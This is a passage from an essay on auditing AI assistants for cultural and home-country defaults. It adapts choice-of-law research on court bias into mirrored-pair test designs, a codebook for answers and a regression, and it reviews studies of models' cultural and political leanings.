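| C3 | A fact about the culture behind each option, but no location | Shares stayed almost the same as in C0 |

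If the models had no default, each culture would get 8.3% of selections in C0. Random guessing would pick the local option in 25% of runs in C1 and C2. Stating the location therefore helped a good deal, but even with the clearest instruction, the best models missed the local option a third of the time.

Arora and colleagues conclude that prompting widened the gap between well-represented and poorly represented cultures. They compared four cultures that the models often chose by default (the UK, the US, South Korea and China) with the three they chose least (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam, in India). Depending on the model, the gap was 10 to 12 points in C0 and 15 to 19 points in C2.

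However, the two figures appear to be on different scales. The C0 figure is a share of a total split among 12 cultures, so the average is 8.3%. The C2 figure is how often a model picks a culture's option when the prompt asks for it, which could be 100% for every culture. To compare them, an auditor needs to know how often the models picked each culture's option in C0 when it was one of the four offered. That rate averages 25%, three times the average share, so multiplying the C0 shares by three gives a rough conversion.

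| Group | Picked by default when on offer | Picked when the prompt asks for it (C2) |
|---|---|---|
| UK, US, South Korea, China | about 41% | about 65% |
| Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria, Assam | about 11% | about 48% |
| Gap | about 30 points | about 17 points |

On a common scale, prompting seems to have narrowed the gap by almost half. The remaining 17 points are a problem, and they measure something close to the asymmetry of a mirrored pair. When a model is told the user's location, it still serves users in London or Seoul better than users in Addis Ababa. In Northern Nigeria, the models chose the local option only 41% of the time, even when the prompt asked for it.

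This shortfall could come from ignorance as well as preference, since a model may not know which of four dishes people eat in Northern Nigeria. The facts in C3 might have shown which explanation is right if Arora and colleagues had included a location with them. They take the unchanged shares as evidence of a deeply rooted default, but a model told where four dishes come from and not who is eating has no reason to change its choice. A prompt with both the facts and the location would be more informative. If the models then chose the Northern Nigerian option as often as the British one, lack of knowledge would be the likely cause of the shortfall.

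In C3, the models also picked the option whose fact came first in 28% to 42% of runs, against the 25% expected by chance. An auditor who writes mirrored pairs should therefore alternate which city the prompt mentions first. Otherwise, a preference for the first city could look like a preference for Chicago.

### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

Researchers have also tested real judges with cases that differ only in location. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges a fictitious car accident case and randomly varied three features. The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, one of which was both parties' home state. The materials made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. These options produced eight versions of the case, and each judge had 50 minutes to decide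 one of them.

The forum mattered because the two states choose the governing law differently. Wyoming follows a fixed rule, *lex loci delicti*, and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, a flexible standard that gives weight to the parties' shared home state.

Judges assigned to Wyoming followed the law about 77% of the time, and judges assigned to South Dakota less than half the time. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann report that judges with the flexible standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway. They found some bias toward plaintiffs but none toward the more sympathetic party. Overall, they see at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions.

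The experiment can't show a homeward trend, because forum law was never a candidate. The judges sat in Wyoming or South Dakota and chose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. An equivalent AI test would ask an American assistant about a call between Lagos and Jakarta. It could make many mistakes there, but favoring its developer's manners over those of the community the facts point to would not be an option on the list. (For evidence about forum law, lawyers have to turn to court records, where Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, found no sign of a bias toward it in vehicle accident cases.)

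A small change to the design would allow a homeward trend to appear. Suppose that every judge sits in Wyoming. Half of them decide a case about an accident in Wyoming between two people from Nebraska, and half decide a case about an accident in Nebraska between two people from Wyoming. Wyoming's rule points to Wyoming law in the first case and Nebraska law in the second. If 90% of judges apply Wyoming law in the first case but only 60% apply Nebraska law in the second, the asymmetry is again 30 percentage points.

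The content of the laws would have to change places too. In the experiment, judges sometimes departed from the law in ways that avoided a cap on damages. If Nebraska had a cap in both versions and Wyoming had none, a judge who wanted an injured plaintiff to recover more would seem to favor Wyoming. Similarly, in a test about manners, if the Chicago norm is always the one that saves the clients from a mistake, a model that chooses whatever helps the clients will appear to favor Chicago.

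### The same problem for AI judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and his collaborators gave AI models the tests that earlier researchers had given to judges. Posner described the results in a lecture in April 2026. In the choice-of-law problem, the models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The human judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes misread the facts or the law.

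The models chose between the same two states' laws as the judges had, so this test could not reveal a home default either. The models could also use the law of Wyoming or South Dakota to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, whereas an assistant answering the junior employee's question has no written rule for choosing between two offices' manners. A model that applies a written rule perfectly can still fall back on American manners when it has no rule to apply.

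A perfect score also depends on what counts as a mistake. South Dakota's standard leaves judges some discretion, and a judge who departs from the expected answer may be using that discretion. Posner noted that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

An earlier experiment is sometimes mentioned alongside this one but did not involve choice of law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. According to Posner, sympathy for the defendant did not affect them, while the human judges gave it some weight.

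### Separating the two languages in an answer

When an auditor translates a prompt, the model reads the case in the new language and usually writes out its reasoning in that language too. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the input and reasoning languages separately. They used 847 personal conflicts from an American-dominated Reddit forum, where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models judged each dilemma in all four combinations of an English or Chinese story with English or Chinese reasoning.

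In one of the stories, wealthy parents won't support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when the story and its reasoning were both in English, and supported them when both were in Chinese. From those two results alone, an auditor can't tell whether the language of the story or the language of the reasoning changed the verdict. With the mixed combinations, the auditor can change one language and keep the other.

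Li and colleagues measured how much the reasoning language changed the share of writers that a model blamed. They compared English with Chinese reasoning on the same stories, once with the stories in English and once in Chinese, and averaged the sizes of the two differences. They measured the effect of the story's language in the same way. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share by 7.2 points on average, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3 points.

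Changing the story's language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did. On the Chinese dilemmas, it reversed clearly more in four of the nine models. More of the reversals from changing the story's language must have canceled out in the average, as some writers were newly blamed and others newly excused. An auditor who reports only averages could miss a large effect on individual users.

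The instruction that set the reasoning language also assigned an identity. For example, it told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. When Li and colleagues asked for Chinese answers based on English moral standards, the effects shrank but did not disappear. Some models also did not follow instructions to reason in English about Chinese stories. When only the models that followed instructions more reliably were included, the reasoning language still had the larger effect on the Chinese dilemmas, but it was 1.6 times as large instead of twice as large.

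For the client call, the simplest precaution is to keep the junior's message and the model's reasoning in English and change only the cities. If the auditor also wants to test Yoruba, trying all four combinations of message language and reasoning language would show whether a private message became more likely because the junior wrote in Yoruba or because the model reasoned in it. Jeripity Venkata's comparison of C3 with C4 has the same ambiguity, because translating the prompt could also have changed the language the model reasoned in.

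### Cases in which place should not matter

Mirrored pairs need cases in which the location is relevant. An auditor also needs control cases, in which the location should make no difference, to find out how much a model's answers change for other reasons. In a control case, a locale swap works like the hiring test, and any consistent change is a fault.

In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models to rate how acceptable various acts were. The prompts were in nine languages, including Danish and Bengali, and did not state a place. The main dilemmas concerned acts like bribery and tax evasion, which people may judge differently depending on how well their country's institutions work. The controls concerned private matters, such as deceiving a friend, where the quality of the courts or the tax office should not affect the rating.

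Powdthavee measured how far the average ratings for each dilemma differed between languages. In the first study, which named the institutional problem openly, the main dilemmas differed no more than the controls. A second study added ambiguous versions that only hinted at the problem, and these differed significantly more between languages than the controls did (p = .007). But the preregistered main test, which compared the ambiguous and explicit versions, was not statistically significant (p = .086).

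The models also rated the acts in the control cases as less acceptable overall. Ratings near the bottom of a scale have less room to differ, which may explain part of the contrast. The second study had only nine control dilemmas. A good control should be as difficult and as open to disagreement as the case it accompanies, so that the two differ only in how relevant the location is.

A control for the client call could keep the two cities, the clients and the senior colleague's mistake. Instead of asking about manners, the junior would give the model two conflicting delivery estimates, one from each office, with the evidence for each, and ask which is more likely to be right. The mirrored version would swap the offices' estimates and evidence. If the model picks the Chicago estimate in 70 of 100 cases when Chicago has the better evidence, but picks the Lagos estimate in only 50 of 100 when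 Lagos has it, local manners can't justify the difference, because the model is giving the same evidence less weight when it comes from Lagos.

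## Coding which norm won and why

After collecting answers to 100 mirrored pairs, an auditor has to record whose norms each answer applied. Outcome coding means doing this by written rules and recording the grounds for each answer as well as the result. Legal scholars have coded court decisions for decades to find out whether judges favor their own law, and much of what they learned is how misleading a simple count can be.

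### Counting decisions under forum law

In the United States, many states replaced fixed choice-of-law rules with flexible methods. These methods came under suspicion because a judge with more discretion has more room to prefer familiar law. *Sticky Beliefs About Transnational Litigation* (Whytock, 2023) quotes a leading scholar who thought the modern methods had an "inherent forum law preference."

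Michael Solimine (1989) and Patrick Borchers (1992) counted how often courts applied forum law. Stuart Thiel (2000) used regression to estimate how much each recorded feature of a case changes the result when the other features stay the same. All three studies seemed to reveal a bias. But Symeon Symeonides reviewed 100 product liability decisions for a 2006 book and concluded that courts "do not unduly favor the law of the forum."

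The word "unduly" may account for some of the disagreement. A court that applies forum law in 70 of 100 cases applies it often, but not unduly often if those 70 cases arose at home between local parties.

Whytock objects that none of the three earlier studies controlled for the merits, meaning how strong the arguments for domestic law were under the rules the court had to follow. If those arguments were usually stronger, impartial judges would also have chosen domestic law at a high rate. The objection applies to Thiel's regression too, because a regression can adjust only for what the researcher has recorded. None of the three studies focused on disputes between countries, either.

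### Whytock's variables

Whytock tried to fix this in 2009 by analyzing 213 US federal trial court decisions in international tort cases, which are claims over injuries and other civil wrongs. The table lists the main things Whytock recorded about each decision.

| Variable | Role in the analysis | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Law applied, domestic or foreign | The outcome | Domestic law in 37.1% of decisions |
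| Location of the conduct and injury | A connecting factor that most rules recognize | One of the two most important predictors |
| Nationality of the parties | Another connecting factor | The other most important predictor |
| Whether a US party wanted domestic law | A test for favoritism toward Americans | No increase in the chance of domestic law |
| The court's choice-of-law method | A test of the suspicion about flexible methods | The Second Restatement, a flexible method, made domestic law less likely than other methods did |

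Whytock does not treat the low rate of 37.1% as proof of impartiality, because a rate alone cannot prove either impartiality or bias.

Whytock estimates that judges applied domestic law almost 90% of the time when the parties, the conduct and the injury were all or mostly domestic, but only 15% of the time when these were all or mostly foreign.

With those two rates, it is possible to predict a court's overall rate from the facts of its cases. Imagine a court in which 30% of the cases have domestic facts and 70% have foreign facts:

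0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 15% = 37.5%

If the proportions were reversed, the same judges with the same habits would apply domestic law 67.5% of the time. The actual rate is informative only beside the rate that the facts predict. (Whether that prediction is the right standard is a separate question, about the baseline.)

The two rates can also go into the asymmetry formula for mirrored pairs. Judges applied domestic law in almost 90% of the cases that pointed to domestic law, and foreign law in 85% of the cases that pointed to foreign law, an asymmetry of less than 5 percentage points. The invented assistant that favored American norms had an asymmetry of 30 points. The comparison is rough because real cases don't come in mirrored pairs. A lawsuit over a factory accident in India may differ from one over a car crash in Ohio in ways that nobody recorded.

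Whytock is also careful about how far the finding extends, since there is evidence that US courts are biased against foreign parties when deciding whether to dismiss a case in favor of a foreign court. A court system can therefore be fairly even-handed about which law to apply but less so about which parties it will hear. An AI system might likewise apply Lagos manners when it should but still trust a delivery estimate less because it came from the Lagos office, so results for the control cases need to be reported separately.

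### Residents, plaintiffs and forum law

Suppose a Nebraska resident sues in a Nebraska court over a car accident in another state, and Nebraska law allows higher damages. A judge who applies Nebraska law may be favoring the court's own law, the local resident, or whoever was hurt. A researcher can't tell which from one decision. That takes many decisions in cases where these motives would lead to different rulings, such as when the local resident is the defendant or the other state's law allows higher damages.

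Klerman tested for all three biases in the vehicle accident cases, using decisions from 1963 to 2018 and a regression that controlled for other factors, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog post *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law* (2022). State courts showed some bias toward residents, but federal courts did not. Both showed some bias toward plaintiffs. Neither showed the bias that scholars had worried about most, a preference for forum law.

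Whytock found no favoritism toward American parties, but the data came only from federal courts. The finding is therefore consistent with Klerman's result and does not show whether state courts favor American parties.

AI assistants may tend to side with the person asking. If most of the users in an audit are in Chicago, that tendency will look like a preference for Chicago's norms, so the auditor has to place the user in Lagos half the time.

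### Disputes that never reach a judge

Even a complete record of court decisions would omit most disputes, because people settle them, drop them or never sue. The disputes that reach judgment are not a random sample, a problem known as case selection.

Its effects can be large enough to reverse a pattern. Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg (1996) examined more than 90,000 civil actions in US federal trial courts. In cases between an American and a non-American, the non-American won 63% of the time, although the conventional wisdom was that foreigners did badly in these courts. Being foreign still improved a party's chances after the researchers controlled for other factors.

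Clermont and Eisenberg firmly rejected the idea that American judges favor foreigners, although the statistics seemed to show it. They thought it more likely that foreigners widely feared a biased court and disliked litigating far from home, so they settled or abandoned their weaker claims and fought only the strong ones.

A second study in 2007 gave the explanation some support. The success rates of foreign and domestic plaintiffs had converged by 2001, moved apart after the attacks of September 11, and then began to converge again. Clermont and Eisenberg suggest that foreigners became more afraid of American courts for a while and again brought only their best cases. This fits the timing, but they inferred the fear from the results and did not measure it.

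Another weakness of court records is that researchers usually learn the facts of a case from the judge who decided it. A judge who has settled on American law may emphasize the American facts in the opinion. A researcher who codes that opinion will then record a case with strong American connections and a decision to match, so the data will not show the bias. Whytock's 2007 dissertation tabulates how selectively judges stated the territorial facts, in a section on threats to its conclusions.

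### The reasons in 15,755 Chinese decisions

Tsang counted 15,755 contract cases from 2007 to 2018 that had a foreign element and were decided under China's choice-of-law statute or the similar rules that came before it. Chinese courts applied Chinese law in 98.10% of them, according to TLB's *The Homeward Trend in Chinese Choice-of-Law Cases*.

Even in the 300 exceptions, the courts rarely applied another country's law. In 175 of them, they applied the law of Hong Kong or Macau, which the statute treats as foreign although both are part of China. In another 85, they applied a treaty, usually a United Nations convention on the sale of goods that resembles Chinese law. The remaining 40 cases, about one in 400 overall, included 18 under English law and three under US law.

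Tsang also coded the reasons, which makes the study more useful to an AI auditor than the headline figure alone, because they show that the 98.10% combines two quite different situations.

In about a third of the cases, the contract had a choice-of-law clause. Nearly all of these clauses chose Chinese law, and only 286 chose foreign law. A court that enforced every clause would still have applied Chinese law in about 95% of these cases, so most of the homeward trend here comes from the parties' own choices. The table shows what happened to the 286 clauses that chose foreign law.

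| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The court applied the foreign law that the parties had chosen | 182 |
| The parties agreed at trial to use Chinese law instead | 24 |
| The court refused because of mandatory Chinese rules or public policy | 34 |
| The court found that nobody had proved the content of the foreign law | 42 |
| Not accounted for in TLB's figures | 4 |

Excluding the 24 cases in which the parties changed their minds, the courts respected a choice of foreign law about 69% of the time. They used escape devices in the 76 cases in the third and fourth rows. Tsang is especially troubled by the 42 failures of proof, because the courts' use of this ground seems arbitrary. It can also only favor Chinese law, since parties don't have to prove Chinese law to a Chinese judge.

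The other two thirds of the contracts had no clause, so the court had to choose the law itself. Foreign law governed at most 118 of these roughly 10,500 cases, so Chinese law governed about 99%. Tsang found that the courts tended to "cherry-pick" factors connected with China and mention no foreign ones. In more than a quarter of these cases, the court said that the contract had its closest connection with China without giving any factors.

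A court that lists only Chinese factors in its opinion can still reach the right result, for instance when nearly everything happened in China. But every case in the study had a foreign element, so an opinion that mentions none is incomplete. Tsang's figures on reasons therefore show a fault in how the courts explained their decisions, but not how many decisions would have been different.

There is little evidence in the data for the critics' explanation that judges were poorly trained. Only 1.43% of the cases lacked a choice-of-law analysis. Courts in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Fujian, commercial provinces with a reputation for good judges, applied Chinese law at least as often as courts elsewhere.

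The wording of the statute is a better candidate. It allows a court to apply the law of the party whose performance is most characteristic of the contract, which in a sale usually means the seller. If a Hamburg factory sells machines to a buyer in Shanghai, this test points to German law. But the statute also mentions the law with the closest connection and does not make clear which test comes first, so a court that dislikes the result of one test can use the other.

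Case selection affects these numbers too. Most of the disputes involved fairly small sums, and arguing about foreign law would have made them much more expensive to litigate. Foreign parties to large deals generally choose arbitration, so their disputes don't appear in the data. The 98.10% describes the cases in which foreign law was least likely to be worth the expense, and none of the figures measures how many of the contracts had stronger ties to China than to anywhere else. An AI audit can combine Whytock's method, which better tests whether judges were biased, with Tsang's, which better records how they justified their decisions.

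### A codebook for AI answers

No published audit of an AI system appears to have coded reasons in this way. Wang and Suresh recorded which country's rules an answer relied on, and Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted American answers by the type of error. Neither team recorded which facts a model treated as reasons for choosing a place, and their prompts left out the location and contained hardly any such facts. The codebook proposed here adapts the court studies to cases like the client call.

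| Field | Possible codes | Counterpart in court studies |
|---|---|---|
| Norm applied | Chicago, Lagos, compromise, other, no choice made | Domestic or foreign law |
| Openness | States its assumption, asks the user, silent | Whether the opinion contains any choice-of-law analysis |
| Factors cited | Location of the junior, the senior colleague, the clients, the account | Connecting factors that the court mentions |
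| Factors ignored | Any of these that the prompt gives and the answer doesn't use | Foreign factors that the court leaves out |
| Bare claim | Yes, if the answer treats one norm as standard and cites no factor | Closest connection declared without any factor |
| User's choice | Whether the prompt asks for a particular place's manners | A choice-of-law clause |
| Escape device | Safety override, custom not verifiable, other, none | Public policy, mandatory rules, foreign law not proved |

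The list of factors should be complete before anyone reads an answer. Whytock's dissertation includes a content analysis of 42 decisions under *Lauritzen*, a 1953 US Supreme Court case that lists the connecting factors for injuries at sea. With a fixed list, a coder can mark each factor as present or absent without having to judge what the opinion was really about. In an audit, the list consists of the facts the auditor put in the prompt.

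To code which norm an answer applied, coders should first record who would hear the recommended correction and when. Those two features are enough here, and a written rule can then convert them into a label. If the advice is to correct the date aloud during the call, the code is Chicago. If the advice is to raise it privately afterward, the code is Lagos. A discreet chat message during the call counts as a compromise, because it gets the date corrected in time without contradicting anyone in front of the clients. People who work in Lagos might object that they would send just such a message. An auditor who kept the two recorded features could then change the rule and relabel the answers without rereading them.

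Escape devices need the most careful definitions because many of them are legitimate. If the wrong date were for an insulin shipment, a sensible adviser might recommend speaking up at once in any city. The safety-override code should apply only to answers containing the claim that some harm outweighs local custom. Otherwise, every practical reason for speaking up would count as an escape.

A system that says it cannot verify a local custom may be honest, but the auditor wants to know whether it applies the same standard to both cities. Suppose it says this in 30 of 100 answers when the facts point to Lagos, and in two of 100 when they point to Chicago. It would then be asking for proof of Lagos manners while usually taking Chicago manners for granted. The system may know less about Lagos, but the user gets Chicago manners either way.

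### Coding one answer

In this version of the case, the junior works in Chicago, while the senior colleague, the clients and the account are all in Lagos. Here is an invented answer:

> Yes, I'd speak up now, but keep it light. Clients value accuracy, and a wrong date gets harder to fix after the call. You could say, "Quick correction on that delivery date." Every office handles hierarchy differently and I can't be sure how yours does, so normal professional practice is the safest guide.

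| Field | Code | Evidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Norm applied | Chicago | The junior corrects the date aloud, during the call |
| Openness | Silent | "Normal professional practice" names no place |
| Factors cited | None | The answer never uses anyone's location |
| Factors ignored | All four, three of which point to Lagos | The prompt gave every location |
| Bare claim | Yes | One norm counts as normal, with no reason given |
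| User's choice | None | The prompt asked only what to do |
| Escape device | Custom not verifiable | "I can't be sure how yours does" |

Coders could disagree about two of these codes. The clients' location should not be marked as cited, even though the answer mentions the clients, because it uses them only as a reason for accuracy and would read the same if they were in Chicago. An answer should count as citing a factor only if it connects the factor to a place. The remark about hierarchy does not count as openness under the codebook, even though the answer notes that offices differ, because it never says whose practice it has adopted.

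The record resembles the Chinese opinions that found a closest connection without naming a factor. Another assistant might recommend speaking up and explain that the junior's own office expects it. Both answers would count as Chicago, so the first row alone doesn't show the difference between them, but the full record does. The junior could challenge the second answer by pointing out that everyone else on the call is in Lagos.

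Coders record the reasons stated in an answer, which may differ from whatever produced the advice. The same is true of the reasons judges give, but an auditor can test an AI system's stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If a system often cites the clients' location, the auditor can move the clients to the other city and see whether the advice changes.

### The home coefficient

The client call has four connecting factors, and each can be in either city, which gives 16 versions. In two of them, all four factors are in the same city, so there is no conflict. The other 14 form seven pairs, and the two versions in each pair are identical except that the cities are swapped. An auditor who runs all of them can estimate how much weight the system gives each factor and whether it still favors its developer's home city after accounting for those weights.

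To include other pairs of cities, the auditor labels the two communities in each case A and B at random. If p is the probability that an answer applies A's norm, a logistic regression, the type that Whytock used for a choice between two laws, can take this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a·Senior + b·Clients + c·Account + d·User + e·First + f·Outspoken + h·Home

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. It is zero when the two norms are equally likely and rises as A's norm becomes more likely. Each variable on the right is +1 if it points to A and −1 if it points to B:

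- **Senior, Clients, Account and User** give the location of each connecting factor. The user is the junior employee.
- **First** records which community the prompt mentions first.
- **Outspoken** records which community has the franker norm.
- **Home** records which community is the developer's. It is 0 if neither is, as in a call between Lagos and Jakarta.

The main quantity is the home coefficient, h, which measures how much more likely a norm is to win because it belongs to the developer's community, after the regression accounts for everything else on the list. If h is zero, the system shows no such preference. For a system built in the United States, a positive h could come from a home default or from a dominant-culture default.

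A simplified version shows how h relates to asymmetry. The invented system that leaned American applied Chicago manners in 90% of the cases whose facts pointed to Chicago, and in 40% of those whose facts pointed to Lagos, if none of its answers were compromises. The log odds are 2.20 for 90% and −0.41 for 40%. Treat all the facts as a single variable with coefficient g:

h + g = 2.20 and h − g = −0.41

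Half the sum of the equations gives h = 0.90, and half their difference gives g = 1.30, so the facts influence this system more than its home norms do. But when the facts are evenly divided and g drops out, an h of 0.90 means that the system applies Chicago manners 71% of the time. For the system that followed the facts 90% of the time in both directions, h is zero. For the one that always applied Chicago manners, the equations have no finite solution, and the auditor should report the counts instead.

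The full regression gives more detail than the asymmetry does. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the senior colleague's location affects the system's advice three times as much as the clients' location does, a result an auditor can discuss with people in both offices. A large d would mean that the system tends to apply the manners of the user's office. If most answers cite the clients' location but b is close to zero, the stated reason has little to do with the advice.

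The regression can't separate the effects of two variables that always move together. In the client call, Chicago always has the franker norm, so Home and Outspoken are identical. The auditor has to add cases in which the home norm is more reserved. Questions about a new colleague's age or salary might work, if evidence from both cities confirms that people in Chicago are more reluctant to ask them.

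The equation also leaves out compromises, because it has only two outcomes. A multinomial regression can include them, because it allows three or more. Dropping compromises would be risky, since a system might compromise mainly when the facts favor the Lagos norm.

### Invented cases and real conversations

Whytock had to worry about the merits because nobody assigns lawsuits at random. An auditor who writes the cases chooses where each person is and can set each fact in Chicago exactly as often as in Lagos. No cases drop out through settlement, and the facts come from the prompt rather than the system's account of them. Case selection therefore can't distort the comparison between cities.

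The auditor still chooses the topics. Cases about contradicting senior colleagues could yield a different h from cases about gifts or punctuality, and neither set represents everything people ask. Auditors might be drawn to dramatic conflicts between cultures, which a system may have learned to handle carefully.

Logs of real conversations contain more natural questions, but they reintroduce case selection. Some people who expect an assistant to give American advice may ask a colleague instead, like the foreigners who avoided American courts. Others may learn to start every question with "I work in Lagos, and my boss is very senior."

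Suppose that 100 people in Lagos have a question about office manners, and that the assistant would apply Lagos norms for 44 of them if they all asked. Sixty have stopped asking it such questions, and it would have applied Lagos norms for only 12 of those. The other 40 have learned to explain their situation and still ask, and 32 of them get advice that follows Lagos norms. The success rate in the logs is therefore 80%, although the rate for all 100 people is 44%. The logged rate could rise further if the assistant's reputation got worse.

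Selection can also make a system look worse than it is, because people may ask an assistant only about unusually awkward situations. Ceron and colleagues found an unjustified American default on 9% of real questions, but that rate covers only the people who still used an assistant and the questions they still asked it.

Auditors can get some of the benefits of both by taking real questions from logs, removing personal details, and rewriting each one as a mirrored pair. Users then supply the wording and topics, while the auditor controls the locations. The questions of the 60 people who gave up would still be missing, and an auditor would have to go to Lagos, or hire someone there, to collect them.

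## Separating the developer's culture from the dominant culture

Suppose an auditor runs this design on an American assistant and gets a home coefficient of 0.90, which means the assistant favors Chicago manners 71% of the time when the facts are evenly divided. The assistant could still be defaulting to the dominant culture, in which case an assistant built in Hangzhou would favor Chicago manners just as strongly. If every system in the test is American, adding more cases can't show whether the preference comes from the developer's culture or the dominant one.

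An origin contrast can help, because it compares systems built in different countries on the same cases. The result is a difference between developers:

origin contrast = share of US-built systems' answers that apply US norms − share of China-built systems' answers that apply US norms

The auditor should also report the lean common to both groups. If the facts are evenly divided, this lean is the average of the two shares minus 50%. The table gives three invented results for calls between Chicago and Hangzhou.

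| Explanation | US-built systems apply Chicago manners | China-built systems apply Chicago manners | Origin contrast (points) | Shared lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home default only | 71% | 29% | 42 | 0 |
| Dominant-culture default only | 71% | 71% | 0 | 21 |
| Some of each | 71% | 60% | 11 | 15.5 |

In the last row, the log odds are 0.90 for the US-built systems and 0.41 for the China-built ones. Half the sum, 0.65, measures how much all the systems favor American norms. Half the difference, 0.25, measures how much each system favors its own developer's norms. Most of the American assistant's coefficient of 0.90 is therefore unrelated to its developer's location.

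This calculation assumes that home defaults are equally strong in both countries. If the China-built systems had no home default, the shared pull would be 0.41 and the American home default 0.49. Calls between Hangzhou and Lagos would help show whether they have one, because American manners aren't an option there. If the China-built systems favor Hangzhou more than the US-built ones do, they probably have a home default.

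### Ten models from each country

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. One had 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex can be justified. The other, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. Each model answered 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, and the researchers averaged the answers.

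They then compared the models' answers with those of people who had answered the same questions. The values survey had 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents, and the moral questionnaire had about 500 from each country. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. In the main comparison, they matched Chinese people's answers with the models' answers in Chinese, and Americans' answers with the models' answers in English.

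All 20 models answered the values survey more like American respondents than Chinese ones, with an average similarity gap of 0.30. The origin effect was 0.03, which implies a gap of about 0.315 for US-built models and 0.285 for China-built ones. If the average gap stayed the same, the origin effect would have to exceed 0.60, twenty times its measured size, for the China-built models to answer more like Chinese respondents than American ones.

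On the moral questionnaire, Haslett and colleagues found no origin effect in this comparison (p > .7). They found a tiny one (0.004) in a second analysis, which included answers from models told they were Chinese or American. When they ran the same analysis on the values survey, matching the language to the respondents raised similarity by 0.042, matching the stated nationality raised it by 0.038, and matching the developer's country raised it by only 0.008.

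The models' American lean on the moral questionnaire is harder to interpret because even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This can happen when people in one sample agree with each other less, because no single set of answers is then close to most of them. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that all 20 models had a much larger American lean than the Chinese average did. The models' lean is therefore real, but part of its size may come from the samples.

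Some individual answers also don't fit the idea that models default to the norms of their developer's home country. Chinese respondents rated homosexuality as less justifiable than Americans did, but the China-built models rated it slightly more justifiable than the US-built models did.

The test is less informative about politics. Haslett and colleagues chose the 19 questions partly because the survey lacked Chinese answers on subjects such as political regimes, where a Chinese developer has the most reason to intervene. The main values comparison also omits five models because they refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion. A refusal can also be a developer's decision, but comparing ratings can't detect refusals.

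### A contrast that changes sign

Wang and Suresh's audit, which asked legal questions without specifying a location, also allows a contrast between its four US-built and three China-built models. In the table, a positive contrast means that models assumed their own developer's country more often than the other group did.

| System prompt | US rules, English questions: US-built | China-built | Contrast | Chinese rules, Chinese questions: China-built | US-built | Contrast |
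|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 16.1% | +13.1 | 61.7% | 42.9% | +18.8 |
| Concise answer requested | 30.0% | 18.9% | +11.1 | 46.1% | 44.6% | +1.5 |
| Single answer demanded | 69.6% | 81.1% | −11.5 | 46.1% | 58.8% | −12.7 |

An auditor who ran only the first condition would report that each group favored its own country's norms by default, while one who ran only the last would report that each favored the other country's.

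Part of the reversal comes from the form of the models' answers rather than the country they favored. With no system prompt, the China-built models compared several countries in 61% of their answers to English questions, against 35% for the US-built models, so fewer of their answers could count as American. Requiring a single answer removed nearly all the comparisons. The US-built models then chose a country other than the United States or China 21% of the time, compared with 9% for the China-built models.

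Answers that apply Chinese rules to an English question are better evidence of a Chinese home default, because neither the language nor the dominant culture favors Chinese rules. With no system prompt, the China-built models gave 14 such answers out of 180, and the US-built models gave one out of 240. But across all three conditions the China-built models gave only 18 in total, and 12 of those came from DeepSeek.

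Seven models are too few to represent two countries. Two of the three China-built models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, yet over the three conditions one assumed Chinese rules for 38% of the Chinese questions and the other for 68%. That 30-point difference is larger than any contrast in the table. Among the US-built models, GPT-5.4 assumed US rules for 25% of the English questions and Gemini for 54%. Wang and Suresh treat the grouping by country as descriptive and the individual model as the main unit of analysis. Replacing a single model could plausibly change the sign of a contrast.

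### Larger differences on political subjects

Studies of politics have found clearer effects of a model's origin. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positively it portrayed the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire because the first prompt is a request for information.

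Buyl and colleagues found that models from Western countries described figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favorably. China-built models were particularly critical of figures known for opposing the Chinese state. The sharpest comparison was between China-built models prompted in Chinese and US-built models prompted in English. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the list of people whom the US-built models rated more favorably.

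That comparison changes the developer and the language together, so it can't isolate the effect of the developer's origin. The averages by region have a milder form of the same problem because models support different languages. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, while Claude supports all six. An auditor could avoid this by comparing models only in languages that all of them support. It would also help to have one outside judge rate every description, because when each model grades its own, a low score can mean either that it wrote a harsher description or that it graded a similar one more harshly.

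Models from the same country also differed noticeably. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) reports that Gemini favored progressive values while Grok leaned toward conservative nationalism, although American companies built both. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's coauthors, told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter given how widely people use these models.

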